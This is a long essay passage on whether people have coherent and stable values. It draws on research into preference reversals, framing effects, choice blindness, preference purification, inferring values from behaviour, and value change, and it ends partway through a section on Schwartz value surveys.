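People can rank the same two gambles in opposite orders depending on how they are asked. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic paired safe gambles with long shots of nearly equal average value. In one pair, the safe gamble offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the gambles in each pair and later named a price for each gamble separately. Of these, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble.

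The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students had been careless because little was at stake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible explanations of this kind and designed experiments to test them. The reversals persisted even with real money at stake. When paid participants chose the safe gamble, they put a higher price on the long shot about 70 per cent of the time, but when they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe gamble only about 13 per cent of the time.

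Some economists objected that the payment rule rewarded honest prices only if people satisfied independence, which many don't. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman answered this in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by using a rule under which only the order of the prices mattered, and the reversals persisted. To find where the conflict arose, they also asked people to choose between each gamble and a fixed sum of cash. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from circular choices. About two thirds came from people pricing the long shot above a sum of cash they would choose over it, likely because people focus more on the dollar prize when they have to answer in dollars. Preference reversals are therefore good evidence that people don't use one fixed scale for both choosing and pricing, but poor evidence that their choices are circular.

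*Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, argues that people may have no particular price in mind until something suggests one. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of about $56 for the keyboard, compared with about $16 for those in the bottom fifth. But the numbers hardly changed how students ranked similar products. In every group, nearly all of them valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the lesser one.

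Other researchers have had trouble finding effects this large. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found that random numbers had only very weak effects on the prices people put on goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Oscar Bergman and colleagues (2010) did find the effect with ordinary goods, but it was weaker in people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. An arbitrary number can probably shift what some people will pay for an unfamiliar product, but a threefold difference is not typical.

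### Fitting one utility function

Gambles chosen to trip people up are weak evidence of how consistent ordinary people are in other choices. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) measured consistency without such gambles in 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, a participant split tokens between a blue account and a red one by picking a point on a line that the computer had drawn at random. Each account had an even chance of being the one that paid out. The slope of the line determined how many tokens in one account a participant had to give up to get one more in the other.

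Suppose one line allows a participant at most 100 blue tokens or 50 red ones, and she takes 20 blue and 40 red. Each blue token uses 1/100 of her budget and each red one 1/50, so she has used all of it (0.2 + 0.8). Another line allows at most 50 blue or 100 red, and there she takes 40 blue and 20 red. That second mix would have used only 0.8 of her budget on the first line (0.4 + 0.4), so she seems to prefer 20 blue and 40 red. But 20 blue and 40 red would have used only 0.8 of her budget on the second line, so she also seems to prefer the opposite. If more tokens are better, no utility function fits both choices.

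The consistency index is the largest fraction by which all of a person's budgets can be multiplied to make such contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.8, because with 80 per cent of her budget she would have no money left after buying either of the rejected mixes. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The Dutch participants averaged about 0.88, so their budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average.

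Scores varied considerably between people. In a 2011 draft, Choi and colleagues reported higher consistency among people with more income and education, among men, and among the young. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, and this changed little when they accounted for past income, risk tolerance and personality. They interpreted the score as a measure of how well people make decisions. But someone could score a perfect 1 while choosing badly, for example by putting every token in the blue account for 25 rounds, even when red tokens were half the price and just as likely to pay. Someone might also score low because they found the graph hard to read, rather than because they had conflicting wants.

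### Moral judgements and the order of questions

Many philosophers treat careful moral judgements about cases as evidence of what people value, so it matters whether those judgements depend on how the cases are described. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safe programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent of 152 people chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When told instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 per cent of a second group of 155 chose it.

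These may not be the same programme, because readers may take "200 will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, leaving the fate of the others open. David Mandel (2014) found that the effect vanished when he wrote "exactly 200", though other researchers have disputed this explanation.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers resist these effects better than other academics. Participants read a version of the disease problem and two cases about a runaway trolley. In one case, a bystander saves five people by flipping a switch that sends the trolley towards one person. In the other, the bystander saves them by pushing a man into its path. People who read about the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly afterwards, while their view of the push moves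 much less. Philosophers showed this effect, and the effect of wording in the disease problem, about as strongly as other academics. Making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to think of different ways to describe the case made no detectable difference. Familiarity with the problems, a stable prior opinion about them and expertise on them did not help either.

The order in which people judge cases can also affect which general moral principles they endorse afterwards, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in an earlier study of 324 professional philosophers. A wish to be consistent may partly explain this. Someone who has just condemned the push may condemn the switch too, on seeing that it also kills one person to save five. She would have felt less pressure to be consistent if she had started with the switch. Her judgements may therefore be coherent and still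 depend on the order of the cases.

These studies compare groups, so they don't show which individuals would have answered differently under another wording. The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton argues in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) that critics have exaggerated the problem, because a group's average can shift even if most people would give the same answer under either wording. The results for philosophers rule out an easy defence of expert judgement, but they don't show that experts' moral opinions depend mostly on how questions are presented.

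In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. They then secretly swapped two of the statements for their opposites, leaving the ratings in place, so that a person who had agreed that some practice was wrong now seemed to have agreed that it was acceptable. When the researchers asked people to read out and explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

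Hall, Johansson and colleagues did something similar with Swedish voters before the 2010 general election. They altered the voters' answers about taxes and other issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that the voters seemed to lean towards the other side. Voters noticed only 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 92 per cent of voters accepted the resulting summary of their position.

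Some participants may have noticed a mismatch and assumed they had misread the question. Others may have been polite, or may have given the best argument they could think of for what the sheet said, since people can argue for a statement without valuing what it recommends. But if people can sincerely explain an opinion they never gave, their explanations are weak evidence of the values they endorse. This fits Manheim's suspicion that people come up with most of their reasons after they choose.

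### Error, construction or difficulty

This inconsistency has three main explanations. People might have stable preferences but make random errors when they act on them. They might have no settled preference about many things, and construct one from cues in the situation. Or they might know what they want but struggle to work out which option provides it.

Random error surely explains part of the evidence, including why people contradict themselves on identical problems and why many apparent circles fade after a statistical correction. But errors around a stable ranking should go in both directions, and in Grether and Plott's experiment the reversals overwhelmingly went in one. Error also doesn't explain why a pretest can pick out the people with circular preferences, or why so many circles consist of fast choices. And the professor with three classrooms changes her ranking for a good reason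 that an observer can't see, so her changes aren't errors.

Ryan Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) tested the third explanation. People typically pay more than $2.50 for a 10 per cent chance of $25, and less than $22.50 for a 90 per cent chance of it. Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) describes this as people giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Many economists have taken this weighting to be a real feature of people's attitudes to risk. Besides ordinary lotteries, Oprea offered riskless versions he called mirrors, which paid 10 per cent of $25 for certain. Such a mirror is worth $2.50, whatever the participant's attitude to risk.

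According to *Casting doubt on risk preferences*, an investment newsletter, 673 volunteers took part in Oprea's experiment. They valued the mirrors and the lotteries similarly, and people who badly misjudged one tended to misjudge the other. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to complexity, since a person who values $2.50 at $4 has made a mistake about the amount.

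Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, attribute the result to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made an error on the comprehension questions, and they chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Banki and colleagues argue that the participants who made errors produced the equivalence of lotteries and mirrors. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that among the quarter who made no errors, the pattern disappears at the median but remains at the mean. They can both be right if most people who understood the task valued the mirrors correctly and a minority got them badly wrong.

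Even if Oprea's data are sound, they don't show whether people value lotteries oddly because lotteries are complicated or value mirrors oddly because they mistake them for lotteries. In the second case, people's attitude to risk would still affect their valuations. In a reply to Data Colada, a research methods blog that had published the criticism, Oprea denied that he was rejecting prospect theory and said his evidence concerned what the theory describes.

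If difficulty causes the inconsistency, people who understand the options better should be more consistent, and some of the evidence fits this. The median participant who passed Oprea's comprehension questions did better with mirrors, high scorers in Bergman's study were less swayed by arbitrary numbers, and educated people were more consistent in the Dutch experiment. People who scored low in any of these studies may still have coherent preferences.

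The trolley cases are different because they require no calculation. The philosophers knew how many people would die in each case, and many had thought about such cases for years, yet the order of the cases still affected their answers. It seems more likely that they formed part of their judgement while answering than that they had a settled judgement and failed to work it out. The business students probably did the same when pricing a keyboard, but some of their preferences were already in place, since nearly all of them valued the keyboard more than the trackball whatever number they started from.

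## Whether coherent values lie behind incoherent choices

People whose choices conflict may still have consistent values. A woman might rank everything she cares about in one order but fail to act on it because she is tired, distracted or bad at arithmetic. If so, we could infer her values from what she would have chosen without those failings. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification, and many behavioural economists rely on some version of it.

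Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, trace the idea that coherent values lie behind incoherent choices through the work of its best-known supporters. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler write that people make bad decisions they would have avoided with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The economist Han Bleichrodt and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Suppose a physician has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and her only guide is a survey in which the patient gave inconsistent answers about medical risks. Bleichrodt and colleagues would use the answers to estimate how much the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, remove both distortions, and pick the treatment with the highest expected utility.

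Purification is easy to accept when everyone agrees on what the person wants. If a household pays more than it needs to for the same electricity because the tariffs are complicated, it has surely made a mistake. Purification is harder to apply to an experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. They asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. If the students had a true valuation of the mug, at least one of these figures is wrong, but nothing in the experiment indicates which.

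### Keeping the rankings that no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank a person's options without deciding which of her choices are mistakes. They rank x above y if she never chooses y when x is available, however the options are presented. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, they leave the pair unranked.

The woman in the money pump takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose that she takes A when all three are on offer. She never takes B when she could have A, so A ranks above B. She never takes C when she could have B, so B ranks above C. But she takes C when the only alternative is A, and A when B is also on offer, so A and C are unranked. The method therefore recommends A when all three are on offer, but can't recommend either A or C over the other when they are the only options.

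The resulting ranking isn't transitive, since A is above B and B is above C, but A isn't above C. But it can't be circular. If it were, we could offer her all the options in the circle at once. Whatever she took, the option ranked just above it would also have been available, which contradicts the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no method can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. Anyone who ranks A above C, for example, has to say that she chose badly when she took C.

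Much more than one pair in three can stay unranked. A student who valued the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller would not rank the mug against any sum between those two amounts. The woman who prefers the larger reward a month ahead but the smaller one on the day does not rank the two rewards. Anna arranges in the morning for an evening without cigarettes but chooses to smoke when the evening comes, so she does not rank those two evenings either.

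Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard some choices before applying the method, for instance those a person made while confused. This would let the method rank more pairs of options, but people disagree about what to discard. Some would ignore Anna's evening choices because she makes them during a craving. Others would ignore her morning choices, because only someone who is about to smoke can fully appreciate what a cigarette is worth to her. Bernheim and Rangel concede that choices alone can't settle such disputes.

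Bernheim describes the method as defining welfare directly in terms of choice, not well-being or underlying objectives, so strictly speaking it isn't purification. When the method leaves a pair of options unranked, Anna might have a preference between them that she fails to act on, or she might have no preference.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think that purification assumes a strange picture of the mind, in which a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell causes lapses of attention, memory and self-control, while the agent has complete and consistent preferences that nobody tries to explain. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in this agent. Consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do, and a mind that reasons without error might still not rank everything.

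Infante and colleagues illustrate this with Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and chooses cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with the same feelings but perfect reasoning, memory, information and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose his reasoning still doesn't settle which is better. He feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and they can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following it. In that case, removing Joe's errors would not make his choices consistent.

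A defender could answer that a fully rational person must have complete preferences, so SuperReasoner would settle on either cake or fruit. But he might do so arbitrarily, and it would be odd to call the result Joe's true preference.

Some economists identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind, which psychologists call System 2, and the shell with the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later and may mostly assist System 1, so there is no reason to expect it to have a full set of preferences of its own. They allow that a two-system model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. This makes purification more plausible for Anna, who says what she wants and takes steps to get it, than for Joe, who has never expressed a view about fruit and cake except through his choices at the counter.

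Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) later acknowledged, in *On the Econ within*, that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised. Another reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is about how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, we don't need to imagine an agent inside Joe who reasons his way to them. This answers the complaint about psychology. But Joe would be consistent whether he always preferred fruit or always preferred cake, so we would still need a reason to attribute one of these preferences to him.

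### One set of acts, several sets of values

Even if consistent values do lie behind Anna's choices, we can't identify them from the choices alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. The paper models behaviour as p(R), where the reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the planner p turns a reward function into behaviour. R stands for what the person values, and p contains all her skills, biases and weaknesses. The observer wants to know R but sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of p and R could produce, just as many pairs of numbers have the same product.

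Suppose Anna only ever faces two situations. In the evening she has a packet of cigarettes on the table and smokes. In the morning she is at the pharmacy and buys nicotine patches. Most people would say that she wants to stop smoking but gives in to cravings in the evening. This is the first explanation in the table, but the other four fit her behavior equally well.

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses |
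|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | Not smoking | Follows her values in the morning and goes against them in the evening |
| Weak-willed, reversed | Smoking | Goes against her values in the morning and follows them in the evening |
| Rational | Smoking in the evening, buying patches in the morning | Always takes the action she values most |
| Perverse | Not smoking in the evening, not buying patches in the morning | Always takes the action she values least |
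| No values | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule: smoke in the evening, buy patches in the morning |

For the rational Anna, R is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. For the perverse Anna, R is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the lowest R. In general, if −p is the planner that treats any values as their opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. For the Anna without values, R is 0 everywhere.

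Asking Anna what she wants doesn't help, because her answer is one more action to explain. The rational Anna values saying that she wants to quit, and the perverse Anna hates saying it. Studying her brain might help more, for example by showing that she compares outcomes rather than just following a fixed rule. But someone would still have to decide which processes in her brain are her values and which interfere with them.

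A friend who wants to help Anna should hide her cigarettes if the first explanation is right and buy her more if the second is. If he assumes nothing about how she chooses, he has no safe option. Whatever he does, she might have values by which he falls short of the best outcome by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would pick out the intended explanation, measuring simplicity by description length. Their argument has three steps.

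1. Given any planner and reward function that fit Anna, a program can reproduce her behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes one short instruction. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than a description of her behaviour.
2. Given a description of her behaviour, a program can construct the rational, perverse and no-values explanations with a few short instructions, such as "assign 1 to whatever she does". So these three are about as short as any explanation that fits.
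3. Reversing an explanation only takes two minus signs. So every explanation is about as long as its reverse.

The result depends on the programming language, since anyone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the explanation they favour. It holds for languages that can express these basic operations briefly, as ordinary programming languages can.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the intended explanation is longer than the three in the second step, because it has to include details that can't be inferred from behaviour. In the experiment with social security numbers, for instance, it would have to specify how far the digits distorted each student's price for each product. People from different cultures disagree about which acts are irrational, and the same person may change her mind after hearing an argument, so there is probably no short rule for identifying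 the mistakes. They offer this only as a conjecture, but the third step alone shows that we can't use simplicity to determine whether Anna wants to quit or to smoke.

People still judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which values a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In Anna's case, one such assumption might be that what people calmly say about their habits is a better guide to their values than what they do during a craving. This favours the first explanation. Her brother might reject that assumption and say she buys patches only because other people disapprove of smoking. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that we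 can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### From no single ranking to no values

Alexey Turchin, who writes about AI safety, goes further and concludes that human values are useful descriptions, not real objects. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. If a person's values are a real object, then a single stable source in her produces her actions, her emotions and what she says she wants.
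2. Her actions, emotions and statements point to different values.
3. Her situation often affects what she does more than her values do.
4. Her values change with her age, mood and company.
5. Her brain doesn't store values separately from memories, beliefs and habits.
6. So there is no such source, and her values are only a way of describing her.

For the third premise, Turchin cites a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which theology students on their way to give a sermon came across a man lying in their path. About 10 per cent of those in a hurry helped him, compared with 63 per cent of those who had time. Turchin doesn't think that descriptions of values are arbitrary. He guesses they could predict perhaps 80 per cent of people's choices, enough for a company deciding what colour of T-shirt to make. He compares them to descriptions of a mountain with several summits,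 which we could count as one mountain, two or three.

The experiments on choice and moral judgement support the second premise. The third is weaker than it looks, because the students may have cared about both the man and being on time, and being in a hurry gave them more to lose by helping him. As for the fifth, a woman can really know French even though her knowledge of it isn't stored separately from her other memories and habits either.

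The main problem is that the first premise is too strong. Something can be real without being a single thing or having sharp boundaries. People who disagree about how many mountains they are looking at can still agree about where the ground is steep. Similarly, the violinist may have no preference between her two job offers and still prefer either to unemployment. A list of what she does and doesn't rank would be a true account of her values, though not a complete ranking.

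Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, calls a person's values contradictory when she has firm opinions that conflict, such as loyalty to her family and equal concern for everyone. He calls them underdefined when she has no strong opinion and her answer depends on how the question is worded. The line between the two is not sharp. Turchin's conclusion fits underdefined values fairly well, since Joe probably had no view about cake and fruit until he saw the counter. It fits contradictory values badly, because someone torn between her family and strangers cares about both.

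We can also describe a contradictory person as several parts that each have consistent preferences. A commenter on Armstrong's post, zulupineapple, suggested that wanting to eat and wanting to be thin are two such parts, and that separating them is the opposite of messiness. Bernheim and Rangel prove a related result about a person who chooses from the same sets of options under several conditions and has a complete ranking under each. Their method ranks one option above another exactly when she prefers it under every condition. Morning Anna and evening Anna disagree about smoking, but both would rather pay less for cigarettes, and both want her brother to live.

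### Building a ranking from partial preferences

Armstrong accepts that human values are contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable. He proposes to build a ranking out of them instead of looking for one that already exists. He starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes while imagining a small part of the world, such as having a cigarette after dinner versus not having one. Each preference has a strength. The person's meta-preferences adjust these strengths and help resolve conflicts, and he then combines the adjusted preferences into a single ranking.

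Suppose Anna's preference for a cigarette after dinner has a strength of 6, and her preference for protecting her health has a strength of 5. If we just compare the two, smoking wins. But she also has a meta-preference not to want cigarettes. If that halves the strength of her preference for smoking to 3, not smoking wins, but if it reduces it by only a tenth, to 5.4, smoking still wins. The result depends on how much weight we give to meta-preferences, and we can't determine that from her choices.

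Turchin objected that many of the partial preferences don't exist in advance. When someone asks him whether he wants tea or coffee, he makes up a picture of each on the spot, and the picture depends on how they ask. Armstrong replied that Turchin might still have tastes that decide the matter, a general liking for pleasure, or meta-preferences about how to handle such choices. He also said the process has many "free variables" and that he was aiming for an acceptable result. So two people could follow his procedure carefully and build different rankings for Anna.

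The statistician Leonard Savage once held preferences that violated independence, a condition he believed a rational person should satisfy. In one problem, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In another, he preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000.

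He therefore imagined a lottery with 100 tickets. In each problem, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option he takes, so only the other 11 matter. On those 11, both problems offer the same choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the certain sum, so he changed his answer to the second problem and said he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Savage could have trusted his original answer to the second problem and changed his answer to the first. Either way he would have ended up with consistent preferences, but that would not show that he had them beforehand.

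## Whether values stay the same over time

When Savage changed his answer about the lotteries, he said he had corrected an error. He could equally have said that he now wanted something different, and his choices would not show which was true. The same doubt applies to larger changes, such as when people take up religions, lose interest in politics or come to love music that used to bore them. If values are static, all these changes must come from new beliefs or new circumstances.

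### What counts as a change of value

A person's values change when she starts or stops caring about something for its own sake. A change in her beliefs or circumstances can look the same from outside. The university applicant no longer wanted to apply because she thought her chances were worse. A woman who works late while she is in debt and goes home at five once she has paid it off may value money as much as before. One check is to imagine the earlier person with her later beliefs and circumstances. If she would have chosen as she does now, her values haven't changed.

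People also act against their values for a while without giving them up. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) give the example of an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client because her manager tells her to. Tzeng and Dignum think people tend to return to their values after compromises like this.

A change of priority is harder to classify. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) revives a 1967 list by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, which distinguishes acquiring or abandoning a value from rescaling, or giving the same values different weights. The list also includes redeploying a value, as when someone who has always cared about fairness to people starts to care about fairness to animals. A woman who prefers adventure to security at twenty and the reverse at fifty may have cared about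 both throughout. She hasn't acquired a value, but if neither her beliefs nor her circumstances explain the switch, her fundamental preferences have changed, which counts against the claim that values are static.

Finally, a person may discover something he already valued. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, separates learning about objective circumstances from learning about one's own tastes. A man who eats his first oyster at forty and loves it would probably have loved one at thirty. Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, suggests asking whether the person could have ended up with a different value from the same starting point. If so, his values have changed, but if the outcome was inevitable, a value he already had has unfolded.

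Suppose a man finds opera dull at thirty, goes every week with a friend, and at thirty-five would give up his holidays for it. If he would have loved opera at thirty had someone explained the plots, he has only learned something. But under Ammann's test, his values have changed if five years of listening made him love opera, and five years of jazz would have made him love jazz instead and left him with no interest in opera.

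A woman who converts to a religion and gives up her career may always have wanted to do what God wants, if there is a God. In that case only her beliefs have changed. We can check this by imagining that she later loses her faith. If she would go straight back to her old ambitions, her belief explains the whole change. If she would still think humility matters more than success, the conversion changed what she values.

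The new parent is the hardest of these cases. A woman who never took much interest in children has a son and would now die for him. Her circumstances have changed, since she had no son to love before, and a defender of static values could say that she always valued any child she might have. This is plausible for someone who had longed for a child. But if she had felt no such longing, saying that she "already valued" her future son means only that she would come to love him once he was born. In that sense, everyone already values everything they will ever love, and nothing could count as a change in values.

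### Stigler and Becker's stable tastes

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argue in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. They say that when people's behaviour changes or differs, economists should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes instead of blaming tastes.

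To make this work, Stigler and Becker assume that people want goods only as a means to more basic things, which they call commodities. People produce these commodities for themselves out of goods, time and skill. In their main example, a person has a utility function U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. How much M he gets depends on the hours he listens and on his "music capital", the skill he has built up through earlier listening and education. U stays the same all his life, and only the capital changes.

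Suppose an hour of opera gives the man one unit of appreciation at thirty and three units at thirty-five. If an hour of his time is worth 30 dollars, the cost of a unit falls from 30 dollars to 10. He therefore "buys" more of it, as he might drive more if petrol became cheaper. The early hours also make later hours more rewarding, so it can be worth sitting through operas he doesn't yet enjoy much.

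Heroin works the other way, because using it reduces the capital. Suppose one dose gives ten units of euphoria at first and only five later. Each unit now costs twice as much, so the user settles for eight units instead of ten, but he needs 1.6 doses to get them. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his tastes haven't changed. His use rises only if his demand for euphoria doesn't fall much when it becomes more expensive. Stigler and Becker infer that a tax will have relatively little effect on how much of a harmful drug addicts use, but a large effect on the use of goods that people enjoy more with practice.

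They explain fashion in a similar way. People want social distinction, and last year's clothes no longer provide it.

The method fits the opera lover well. To apply it to the new mother, we would have to say that she always wanted something like love or meaning and that her son has made it easier to get. This may be true, but it leaves out that she wants him in particular and wouldn't trade him for an easier source of meaning.

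### Whether anything could refute them

Callahan (2001), in a commentary also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, finds Stigler and Becker's thesis startling. He points out that we would ordinarily say someone's tastes have changed if he liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year. Stigler and Becker could answer that he has always wanted variety. If he goes back to chocolate the year after, this confirms their answer, and if he sticks with vanilla for life, they can say he has become skilled at enjoying it.

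Stigler and Becker's individual explanations can fail. If heroin users cut back sharply whenever the price rose, that would count against their account of heroin. But an economist could then propose a different commodity or kind of capital and keep the assumption that tastes are stable. Stigler and Becker complain that changing tastes have "endless degrees of freedom" and so can explain anything, but commodities and capital that nobody observes directly have much the same freedom.

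In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", Stigler and Becker come closest to making a risky claim when they discuss time. They accept that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply that people don't discount the future at all. Many people do seem to want rewards sooner, but Stigler and Becker reply that they know of no significant behaviour that time preference has helped to explain.

Stigler and Becker's central claim is that economists "may usefully treat" tastes as stable. They don't claim to have proved that tastes are stable, and they want readers to judge the hypothesis by the explanations it yields. They call it trivial in one sense, because it merely tells economists to apply standard economic logic as far as possible. An economist could follow this advice and still believe that people's values change. They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted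 to alcohol and others to Mozart, so they accept that some differences remain unexplained. They do establish that a lasting change in behaviour is not enough to show a change in values.

### Values a person could not have had before

Ammann argues that human values must be malleable because the world contains more than any person has considered. Her argument goes roughly like this.

1. Human minds are limited and don't begin with a complete picture of the world.
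2. People therefore sometimes meet situations that are new to them and on which they have no view.
3. To deal with these situations, they have to form a view about what matters in them.
4. They can't have held all these views in a latent form, because they had no way to represent the things the views are about.
5. So people's values sometimes change.

The fourth step doesn't necessarily follow. Someone hearing of artificial wombs for the first time may form an opinion of them based on what she already cares about, such as health, freedom and parenthood, without acquiring any new values.

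Ammann's example of a child who hates violence is better. He might grow up to be a pacifist, or he might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. If these two possible adults differ because they disagree about what prevents violence, the difference is one of belief. But the pacifist might come to think force is wrong even when it would prevent more violence. His childhood hatred of violence didn't settle that question, so whatever did settle it added something to his values.

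A strict critic could say this fills a gap rather than changes a value. Ammann counts it as a change because her definition includes refining or adding a value as well as replacing one. Nickel gives a similar example of a teenager in the 1990s who discovers the internet and comes to value open access and a playful kind of online friendship. He gives up no earlier value, since he had none about life online. This broader definition makes it fairly easy to show that values change, but that is a weaker conclusion than that people regularly drop the values they had.

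A defender of static values may say that only instrumental values change. In one of Ammann's examples, a man named Garry learns to love poetry, but perhaps he always wanted pleasure and has just found a new source of it. Ammann replies that we can explain any change by supposing a deeper value behind it. Knowing that Garry wants pleasure doesn't help us predict whether he will take up poetry or jazz.

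The claim about pleasure sometimes has content, though. If Garry would drop poetry as soon as something else pleased him more, poetry is only a means to pleasure for him. If he wants people to go on reading poems after his death, when he will get no pleasure from it, he cares about poetry itself.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change people, including what they care about, in ways they can't properly imagine beforehand. These experiences create a problem for anyone who tries to decide as the university applicant did, by assigning a value to each outcome. A childless woman might give parenthood a value of 3, while the mother she would become would give it 10. She doesn't know the second number, and even if she did, she would still have to decide which of the two to use.

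Other parents can tell her how happy they are, but they are judging with the values that parenthood gave them. A sceptic could say that the mother, like the man who ate his first oyster, has learned what the experience is like, and that this knowledge explains the higher number. The example would then no longer show that values change, though Paul's problem for decision-making would remain, because the woman can't get the knowledge without having the child.

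The parent in Paul's example may be changed by something that happens to her, but people can also work towards a value they don't yet have, as the philosopher Agnes Callard describes in *Aspiration* (2018). A man might go to the opera because he suspects it has something worth loving, although he can't yet say what. Callard calls reasons like his proleptic because he is acting in anticipation of a value he only partly grasps.

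Stigler and Becker also explain why a bored man keeps buying opera tickets, but they treat him as investing in future enjoyment. The two accounts imply different choices if someone offers him a pill that would make television as enjoyable as opera would eventually be. An investor should take the pill and save the price of the tickets. Callard's aspirant would probably refuse, because he wants to become someone who cares about opera, and enjoying television wouldn't achieve that.

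In *The Practice of Value*, the philosopher Raz (2001) adds that some values exist only if social practices sustain them now or did so in the past. Excellence in opera, for example, would not exist if people had never sung, attended, taught and argued about operas. A value can outlast the practices behind it. The Greeks who staged the first tragedies are long gone, but anyone can still appreciate the excellence of Greek tragedy. Raz rejects the idea that things are valuable only in societies that think so, and he doesn't conclude that every practice produces something good.

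Raz is writing about what is worth valuing, not about what people do value. His claim still limits which values could be fixed in human nature, since nobody could have loved opera before it existed. Stigler and Becker could reply that people always wanted music appreciation, and that opera was a new way to produce it. Raz's claim also doesn't show that any one person's values change, since someone might love opera from childhood until death.

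### Ratings of values over the years

Psychologists often measure values with questionnaires based on the work of Shalom Schwartz, who identified a set of basic values such as security, achievement and benevolence. He thought of them as a system in which some values oppose others. For example, Tzeng and Dignum write that power and achievement may conflict with benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone). Participants rate how important each value is to them, and researchers who follow the same people for years can check two kinds of stability.

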